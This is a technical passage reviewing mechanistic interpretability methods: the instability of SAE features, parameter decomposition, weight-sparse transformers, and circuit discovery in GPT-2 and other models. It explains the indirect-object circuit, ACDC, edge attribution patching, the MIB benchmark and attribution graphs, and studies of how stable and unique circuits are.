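Training an SAE twice with the same settings can give different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, varying only the random numbers each SAE started from. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it (an angle of up to about 46 degrees). Stable features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable ones in at most 5%.

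In the main experiment, about 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The proportions depended on the type of SAE and on how many units could be active:

| Type of SAE | Active units | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| Keeps the strongest units | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| Keeps the strongest units | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |
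| Learned threshold for each unit | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |

The most reproducible SAE in the table also leaves the largest remainder. More training reduced the unstable share in the main experiment only until it levelled off at about 8%.

Because unstable features are rarely active, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable features also responded more often to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words. But a sensible-looking explanation is not enough to identify the reproducible features. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the share of stable features fell sharply, yet automated explanations of the features could still score well.

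Taken together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. The superposition example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE learns the three directions from that example, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane, and another learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can describe any point in the plane. But each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of the features counts as reappearing.

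Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which shared a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Sharing a region is therefore enough to make features unstable. As the researchers acknowledge, some unstable features in real models may have other causes, and the exact reappearance rates depend on the thresholds they chose.

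Where the explanation holds, an investigator has good evidence for the boundary around the region but little for any particular division inside it, so treating the whole region as one part would be safer. Another option is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE.

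### Dividing the weights

SAEs divide a network's activations, but the weights determine how one set of activations produces the next. Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and look for components of the same length that add up to it:

θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C

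Each component can have nonzero entries anywhere, so it can span multiple neurons, heads and layers. In one illustration, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons across several layers, and a single component contains all of it.

There are endless ways to write a list of numbers as a sum, so Braun and colleagues set three aims:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights. This differs from the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns how well the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour.
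- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as little computation as possible, which in practice means few directions and few layers.

The aims constrain each other. Treating the whole network as one component is faithful and never requires more than one component, but that component is not simple. Treating every weight as its own component is faithful and simple, but almost every input then requires a vast number of components.

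To find a compromise, Braun and colleagues estimated how much each component contributed to the output on a given input. They then ran the network with only the few components that contributed most and adjusted these until the output matched the original. They tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One represented features in superposition, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms with small errors in all three.

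Braun and colleagues had to choose in advance how many components to keep, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) removes this requirement. An additional network predicts how important each component is on each input, and the researchers ablate the unimportant ones by random amounts to check that the output stays the same. The method worked on the earlier toy networks and on harder ones. But each component reads one direction and writes one direction within a single layer, so researchers who want a mechanism that spans several layers have to group components afterwards, and must again choose a partition.

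Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They ablated unimportant components at random, and also searched for the combinations that did the most damage and trained the components to withstand them. This makes it harder to miss joint effects. If one component raises an output by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both changes nothing, so someone who tests them only together will discard both. The method requires the output to hold under every combination of ablations, including removing only one of the two, so both components count as important.

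The researchers divided the model's weight matrices into 38,912 components. About 10,000 of these were still in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. The next table gives the model's prediction error when they kept different sets of components. For each result, the last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it did equally well.

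| Components kept | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones partly ablated at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The method therefore leaves out two things. The first is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components, which has little effect on the prediction error. The second is the set of components that a researcher treats as unimportant on a given input, and omitting them increases the error considerably more. Such losses are not unusual in the field. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier SAE with 16 million units that reduced GPT-4's performance to the equivalent of 10% of its training when it replaced the activations of just one layer, although they caution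 that such comparisons between models are rough.

The unimportant components can also do far more damage in combination than these averages suggest. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. They doubt that complete resistance to such searches would be desirable, but the result resembles the earlier example of the hundred weak links, where parts that each seemed negligible mattered a great deal together.

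This method handled feature splitting better than its rivals. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number, and the model always ended up using 6,500 to 7,000, counted somewhat differently from the figure above. With transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate what an MLP does instead of copying its activations, the number of units in use rose almost in proportion to the number available. The requirement to cover every combination of ablations explains the difference. If training split one mechanism into many narrow copies and marked only one as important, leaving the others partly switched on would make the output too strong.

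The number of parts is therefore less arbitrary than with an SAE, but the investigator still chooses how heavily to weight each aim, what level of importance is low enough to ignore, and whether to group components. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident they chose the best measure of simplicity.

Dividing the weights can reveal functions that are spread across attention heads. One head in the model's second layer attends mostly to the previous token, and a researcher who works with heads would probably call it the "previous token head". Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of components that produce this behaviour across several heads. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. A circuit containing only the "previous token head" would have left out part of the mechanism.

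It is not yet clear how well parameter decomposition will work on large models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) combines it with transcoders and applies this version to GPT-2, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b. Qwen-3-8b has about a hundred times as many parameters as Bushnaq and colleagues' model. The paper reports better scores than a variant of Bushnaq and colleagues' method on all three models, but it uses its own measures, and no model of this size has a known set of mechanisms to compare the results with.

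### Training networks with fewer connections

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to divide. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. They then looked for the smallest circuits that could perform a set of simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. Removing a circuit from a sparse model severely impaired the model's performance on the task, which suggests that the rest of the network contained no adequate backup.

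Weight sparsity makes individual connections visible. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights each have an interpretable role, a far larger fraction than in dense models. But one weight can still belong to several circuits and contribute differently to each, so sparsity does not guarantee that circuits have separate parts.

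Researchers choose how many weights may differ from zero, and a lower number makes the model less capable, because a dense network of the same size could use the weights that the sparse one has to leave at zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes the sparse models as keeping "some language modeling capability". The 16-fold figure does not reflect this loss, because it compares models that predict text equally well, not models of the same size. Researchers also choose how accurate a circuit has to be, since Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections.

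A sparse model's neurons and weights are its actual parts, so there is no reconstruction error. But this approach can leave out the model that people wanted to understand. Most language models in use are dense, and a sparse model trained on the same text may perform the same task differently. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They trained the pair so that a computation could switch between sparse and dense layers and still predict text well. Where the translation is inexact, it again leaves a remainder, which is whatever the dense model does that the sparse one does not reproduce.

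## How a circuit is separated from the rest of a network

After choosing their units, researchers still have to decide which ones belong to the circuit for a particular behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, so a circuit includes particular connections as well as components. To find one, researchers ablate the parts they think are irrelevant and check whether the behaviour persists. These tests resemble the bottom-up half of mutual manipulability, applied to thousands of candidate parts.

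*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it and a number that measures it. They then divide the network into nodes and the edges that connect them. Finally, they ablate the parts one at a time and keep only those needed for the behaviour. This last step requires several more choices, any of which can move the boundary. The table shows the choices Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made in *Interpretability in the Wild*, an early and much-studied search for a circuit in GPT-2 small.

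| Choice | What Wang and colleagues chose |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and prompts | Completing sentences from 15 templates with the right name |
| Output measure | The gap between the model's scores for two names |
| Nodes and edges | Attention heads at particular token positions, and the routes between them |
| Ablation | Average values over similar sentences with three different names |
| Importance score | Change in the output measure when one route carries values from another sentence |
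| Cut-off | Mostly a judgement about which effects stood out, but 2% for one group of heads |
| Check | Faithfulness, completeness and minimality |

### The behaviour and its measure

GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification. A simple rule is enough: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

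They measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is the score for the correct name ("Mary") minus the score for the other name ("John"). Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

The model looks less competent on other measures. The right name had an average probability of 49%, because the model also gave some probability to words that were neither name. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, reports that GPT-2 small gave the right answer on 92% of the benchmark's prompts for this task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The logit difference compares only the two names, so a circuit found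 with it explains how the model chooses between them, but not necessarily why it predicts a name at all.

### What replaces the ablated parts

Researchers also have to choose what an ablated head outputs. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's usual output even when it carries no information about the task. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three different names. If they had averaged over the original sentences, which all repeat a name, the replacement would still have carried the information that some name occurred twice. A head that only carried this information would then have seemed irrelevant.

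The third option is to resample from a single alternative prompt, called the counterfactual, so that the replacement values are ones the network actually produces. But anything the two prompts have in common survives the ablation, and the components that supply it are treated as background conditions. If a name should come next in both prompts, for example, the circuit will leave out the components that lead the model to predict a name rather than another kind of word. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For instance, replacing one of the names with a random one turns the task into choosing the right name over a random name.

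The choice of replacement value can determine whether a search works. Conmy and colleagues tested their search method on two tiny transformers whose circuits they already knew. The method recovered the circuits perfectly when they used zeros as replacements but did badly when they used resampled values, although they generally prefer resampling for language models.

### The heads in the indirect-object circuit

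Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output, first finding the heads that directly affect it, then the heads that affect those, and so on. To test whether one head directly affects another, they replaced the first head's output with its output on a three-name sentence, but only along the direct route between the two. They held every other head at its original value. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

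| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
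| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) pass on two signals, the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. The position contributes about 2.3 times as much to the logit difference as the name does.

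Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. When they ablated the three known name movers at once, to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added to the circuit the eight heads that had an effect of more than 2% after this ablation and were not already in another group. This is the largest group in the circuit, and its boundary depends on the 2% cutoff, a selection they call arbitrary.

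They left the MLPs running throughout. When they ablated the MLPs one at a time, only the first had much effect on the task, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to perform it. The circuit therefore depends on the later MLPs jointly, even though it doesn't include them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness measures how much of a behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mueller and colleagues define it as

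faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model scores 0.5 and the circuit scores 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 80%. If the ablated score weren't subtracted, even an empty circuit would appear 12.5% faithful. Faithfulness can also exceed 100%, such as when the circuit omits heads that make the right answer less likely.

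Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. In the earlier example of a bulb with an automatic spare, a circuit that contains only the main bulb gives the full amount of light. To expose the omission, we remove the main bulb from both the circuit and the whole device. The circuit goes dark, while the device switches to the spare. A circuit C of a model M is complete if the two perform similarly after we remove the same set K from both, whatever components of C we put in K:

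incompleteness = |score(C without K) − score(M without K)|

Minimality requires every component to make a difference in at least one situation. In a circuit with a main bulb and a spare, removing the spare has no effect while the main bulb is in place, but it does once the main bulb is gone, so the circuit is minimal.

The indirect-object circuit passed the test of minimality, but some heads barely passed. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The incompleteness scores were small for random subsets and for whole groups. But when the researchers built subsets step by step to maximize the score, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.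 Most of these subsets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

They also tested a smaller circuit with 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads, among others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it matched the model more closely than the larger circuit did, and faithfulness alone would have favoured it. The smaller circuit was less complete on the tests with random subsets and whole groups, but the two circuits did about equally badly on the harder step-by-step search.

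The circuit helped Wang and colleagues find inputs that mislead the model. Since the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, they inserted a sentence that repeated the correct name too, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". The researchers' knowledge of the circuit applied to sentences from their original templates, which could not have revealed this behavior.

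### Pruning edge by edge

Searching by hand is laborious, so Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). The algorithm starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries removing each incoming edge in turn by replacing the edge's value with the one from the counterfactual prompt. If the KL divergence from the full model's predictions rises by less than a threshold τ, the algorithm removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge. Later tests use the remaining graph, so the effect of removing an edge depends on which edges have already been removed.

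We can illustrate the threshold with an invented network of six heads, A to F. It scores 4 on a task when nothing is ablated and 0 when everything is. Heads A, B and C contribute 2, 0.7 and 0.3 to the score, and either D or E can supply the remaining 1 alone. F affects the output only through C, and C contributes nothing without F. To keep the arithmetic simple, we apply the threshold to the fall in score instead of the rise in KL divergence, and we test D before E.

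| Threshold | Heads in the circuit | Score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A, B, C, E, F | 4.0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | A, B, E | 3.7 | 93% |
| 0.8 | A, E | 3.0 | 75% |
| 1.5 | A | 2.0 | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 removes F as well as C, because F reaches the output only through C. Raising it to 0.8 also removes B. The losses from B and C are each below 0.8 but add up to 1, which is possible because the threshold limits only the loss at each step. D does not appear at any threshold, because E can still replace D when the algorithm tests D. If we tested E first, the circuit would contain D instead of E. Conmy and colleagues report one real case in which the order of testing affected their results.

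ACDC's most successful test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five component types in the known circuit. ACDC was worse at finding components that oppose the right answer, such as negative name mover heads. Removing one of these heads raises the logit difference, so an algorithm designed to preserve a high logit difference will discard it. When ACDC used KL divergence instead, it recovered these heads only at very low thresholds.

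### Estimating importance from gradients

Running the network again for every edge becomes too slow in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from a small, fixed number of runs. It uses gradients, which show how quickly the output measure changes as each internal value changes:

estimated effect = (counterfactual value − original value) × gradient

This estimate is accurate if the output responds in proportion to the change. Suppose instead that the output equals *x* up to a maximum of 1, and that ablation lowers *x* from 3 to 0. The output falls by 1, but the estimated effect is zero because the output is already at its maximum at *x* = 3, where the gradient is zero. A variant called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages the gradient over several points between the two values, which takes more computation. With five evenly spaced points, two of which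 lie below 1, it estimates a fall of 1.2, which is much closer to the actual fall.

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if all the others were present. In the six-head network, D and E would each score zero, and a better approximation would not change this, because removing either alone has no effect. A threshold of 0.2 would then keep A, B, C and F, which are 75% faithful, whereas ACDC keeps E and reaches 100% with the same threshold.

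*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) deals with this by optimising all the edges together. It reports circuits in CodeLlama-13B that matched the model's performance with 0.04% of its edges. The choice of method can matter a great deal for circuits this sparse. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the accuracy of models with more than 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%.

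### Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark to compare methods on the same prompts, counterfactuals and models, the largest of which is Llama-3.1 8B. To avoid depending on a single size cut-off, they compute faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Their circuit-model distance is the average gap between these values and 100% faithfulness, so 0 is best.

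*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports how new methods performed in a competition based on the benchmark, which three teams entered. The last two rows of the table are entries in that competition, and dashes mark combinations without a score.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
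|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact effect of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Discarding edges with unstable effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – |

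Most methods do very well on the indirect-object task and worse on the science questions. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best. On Qwen-2.5, calculating each edge's exact effect did worse than estimating it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had to use fewer examples for the slower exact method, and the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

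Circuits small enough to read have little effect on the scores. Circuits with less than 3% of the edges make up only 3% of the range being averaged, so a method could score 0.03 even if all its circuits of that size failed completely. The 68 edges that ACDC found are about 0.2% of the edges in GPT-2 small. The small weight given to such circuits may help explain why EAP-IG does so well on the benchmark and so badly in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, though the two also use different tasks.

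Researchers disagree about what the benchmark should reward. The distance score penalises circuits that do better than the model as well as circuits that do worse. Mueller and colleagues therefore also report average faithfulness, which rewards finding components that help. On that measure, one version of EAP-IG scored 3.20 for the indirect-object task in Gemma-2, so its circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the model did. These circuits describe the model poorly even though they do the task well. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to the distance score because a method that correctly identifies strong negative components will include them, which can lower the circuit's faithfulness.

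All these scores compare a circuit's output with the model's, but different circuits can have the same output. So Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit, and measured how often each method ranked an edge inside the circuit above an edge outside it. The best method was right 81% of the time, while ranking edges by their exact individual effects was right only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

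### Attribution graphs

ACDC and EAP are usually applied to the network's own heads and layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) builds circuits from features instead. It first constructs a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLPs. Each transcoder feature can contribute to several later layers. The paper then builds an attribution graph for a single prompt, which shows how strongly each active feature and input token affects later features and the output. It applies this method to an 18-layer language model.

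The transcoder does not imitate the MLPs perfectly. Error nodes add the part it misses back into the calculation, so that the graph matches the original model on that prompt. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for drawing these graphs, calculates how error nodes affect features and outputs, but not what affects the error nodes. An influence that passes through an error node therefore appears in the graph to start there.

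Researchers also fix the attention patterns, and the numbers that the normalisation steps divide by, at their values on the prompt. *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, explains that this makes the interactions between features linear, so a feature's total input is a sum of separate contributions. The graph is still too large to read, so researchers prune the nodes and edges that influence the output least, which requires another cut-off.

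These choices exclude several kinds of interaction before the search begins:

- how features determine where an attention head attends
- how one feature changes the strength of others through normalisation
- what produces the activity in the error nodes
- joint effects of many influences that are each too weak to survive pruning.

The first exclusion would remove much of the indirect-object circuit, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. With attention fixed, the graph could show information about "Mary" moving to the end of the sentence, but not why the name movers attended to "Mary" rather than "John". The fixed attention pattern would already include the S-inhibition heads' main effect, so the graph would leave that effect out. It would also leave out most of the effect of the duplicate token and induction heads, which act mainly through the S-inhibition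 heads.

Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's work, reports that the graphs provide satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts. This figure is a judgement about how often the method is useful, not a measure of how much of the model's computation it captures. According to the notes, the graphs are also harder to interpret when a feature's role is to prevent an output.

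### Adding attention to the graph

An attention head decides how much one position draws on another by comparing a query from the first with a key from the second. If x_q and x_k are the activations at the two positions and W is a matrix that belongs to the head, the score is

attention score = x_qᵀ W x_k

When we write each activation as a sum of features, the attention score becomes a sum with a term for every pair of features, one from each position. Removing either feature removes the whole term, so each term is a joint effect, as with the torch's bulb and battery. With 50 active features at each position, a single head has 2,500 terms for one pair of positions.

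*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to attribution graphs. The graphs then include part of what the boundary had excluded, but there are many more interactions to examine. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which an attention head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable components. A head attends strongly when the query and the key match within these components. Lee and colleagues developed the method in a simplified setting before applying it to large language models, and they still describe the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

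## How well circuit boundaries hold up

The invented six-head network that illustrated ACDC has two fully faithful circuits. One contains heads A, B, C, D and F, and the other has E in place of D. Each omits a real contributor, because D and E back each other up, and testing the circuits on more prompts will not decide between them. More prompts would fix a different problem. When researchers estimate the heads' effects from too few prompts, head C may pass the threshold in one sample and miss it in the next, although its average effect is the same.

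When two published circuits for the same behaviour disagree, the network may have several valid circuits, the estimate may be unstable, or the circuits may leave out parts that matter. These problems can occur together, but they need different remedies.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

Counting the circuits that pass a test requires trying them all, which is feasible only in tiny networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits that gave the right answer on every test input.

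Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. Even a single neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any value above 0.25 as "on", but AND if we count only values above 0.75. They accepted an interpretation only if each neuron's on-off values followed consistently from those of the neurons feeding it. This ruled out some combinations, but the perfect circuits still had an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

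Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for the neurons that carry it out. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To test a proposed match, they change an intermediate step of the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the neurons, and check that the algorithm and the network still give the same output. This test is stricter than comparing final answers because researchers intervene inside the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

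As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are underestimates because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components. Training a network on up to four logic tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

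The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. A perfect circuit usually stays perfect if we add a connection that makes no difference, so some of the 85 may be near-copies of each other. The circuit test also compares only final answers on a very simple task, and a test of completeness might have excluded many of the circuits. But preferring the simplest circuit would not have been enough to identify a single explanation, since Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not do so.

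Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* leaves open whether large models have the same problem, though it reasonably asks for an argument from anyone who thinks they don't. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) includes a theorem that, under certain assumptions about the model, disjoint circuits exist for the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that models sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel. In such a model, disagreement between circuits would reflect how the model works rather than a flaw in the search.

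### How the score depends on the ablation and the prompt

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported that common measures of a circuit's faithfulness are sensitive to how researchers set up the evaluation. This makes it harder to tell whether two circuits are equally good. They also found that a circuit with a good average score can have very bad scores on individual prompts.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces most of the extreme scores on single prompts to the division in the formula for faithfulness. It measures unfaithfulness, which is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1. If changing a prompt shifts the full model's output measure by 0.8 and the circuit's by 0.6, the gap is 0.2 and the unfaithfulness is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If changing another prompt shifts them by 0.01 and 0.11 respectively, the gap is half as large, but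 the unfaithfulness is 0.1/0.01, or 10.

In one example, adding edges to a 31-edge circuit raised its unfaithfulness from 0.27 to about 80. Across prompts, the worst scores tended to occur where the model's own response was weakest, and the raw gaps there tended to be small. Part of the effect is real, since a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of a weak response than of a strong one. But an extreme score on one prompt is poor evidence that the circuit is wrong, and researchers can guard against misreading it by also reporting the raw gap.

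The choice of ablation is a more serious problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the settings of the EAP family of methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. On the indirect-object task, two combinations of settings produced the same six-edge circuit. Its error was 69% when the replacement values came from a counterfactual prompt and 82% when they were averages for each position in the text.

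The ablation also affects which edges the search selects. The next table gives results for the task of completing a range of years, with other settings held constant. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Replacement values | Edges in the circuit | Circuit error | Overlap with the circuit in the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall averages | 28 | 19% | 100% |
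| From a counterfactual prompt | 16 | 20% | 57% |
| Averages for each position | 33 | 41% | 30% |

The first two circuits have almost the same error, so these scores give little reason to prefer either. The results for the indirect-object task are weaker evidence of non-uniqueness. All seven combinations of settings gave circuits with 3 to 12 edges and errors of at least 69%. These circuits are too inaccurate to serve as explanations, so their disagreement does not show that the model has several good ones.

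Even so, the circuits that a search finds contain some information about the model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied eight analytic choices, including the ablation, output measure, prompt wording and circuit size. At a fixed size, the discovered circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of that size. But the discovered circuits' agreement in function was barely above chance, and the paper covers only one model and one task.

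*CIRCUS* (2026) measures this variation by running the search under many settings. It sorts the edges into a core that nearly always appears, a contingent group that appears under some settings, and noise. This is more informative than a single circuit, but how often an edge appears depends on which settings the researcher includes. If every setting uses the same kind of ablation, an edge can look robust only because all the searches share that ablation's bias. The experiments cover short factual prompts and models with one to two billion parameters.

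### Resampled and reworded prompts

Researchers usually want a circuit that applies to all prompts of some kind, but they have only a sample of those prompts. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation. They want to estimate an edge's average effect over all such prompts. An estimate from a sample is unreliable if the effect varies greatly between prompts.

In GPT-2 small, the effect of ablating each edge was calculated exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so an edge's importance varies between prompts. With the gradient-based estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds considerable noise to the real variation.

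To see how this affects circuits, the researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original one, picking prompts at random and allowing repeats. Each new dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges. The overlap was 0.79 when they generated new datasets of the same general kind and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

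Rewording thus appeared to matter less than resampling, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the resampling averages include a subject-verb agreement task whose prompts the researchers did not paraphrase. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples, a standard that the average circuit in their study does not meet.

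Wu and colleagues show that part of this instability comes from the method. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average gradient across the steps. Suppose the value rises from 0 to 0.9 in one step, where the gradient is 1, and from 0.9 to 1 in the next, where the gradient is 0. The output rises by 0.9, but EAP-IG estimates 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change during that step, which gives the correct 0.9. On resampled data, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful.

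Wording still affects which circuit is found, even with better estimates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also differed between templates in the indirect-object and year-range tasks. This seems to conflict with the results of Méloux and colleagues, who found high overlap after paraphrasing the prompts for those two tasks, possibly because they averaged over many prompts before selecting a circuit. Two averages can be similar even if each combines several quite different circuits.

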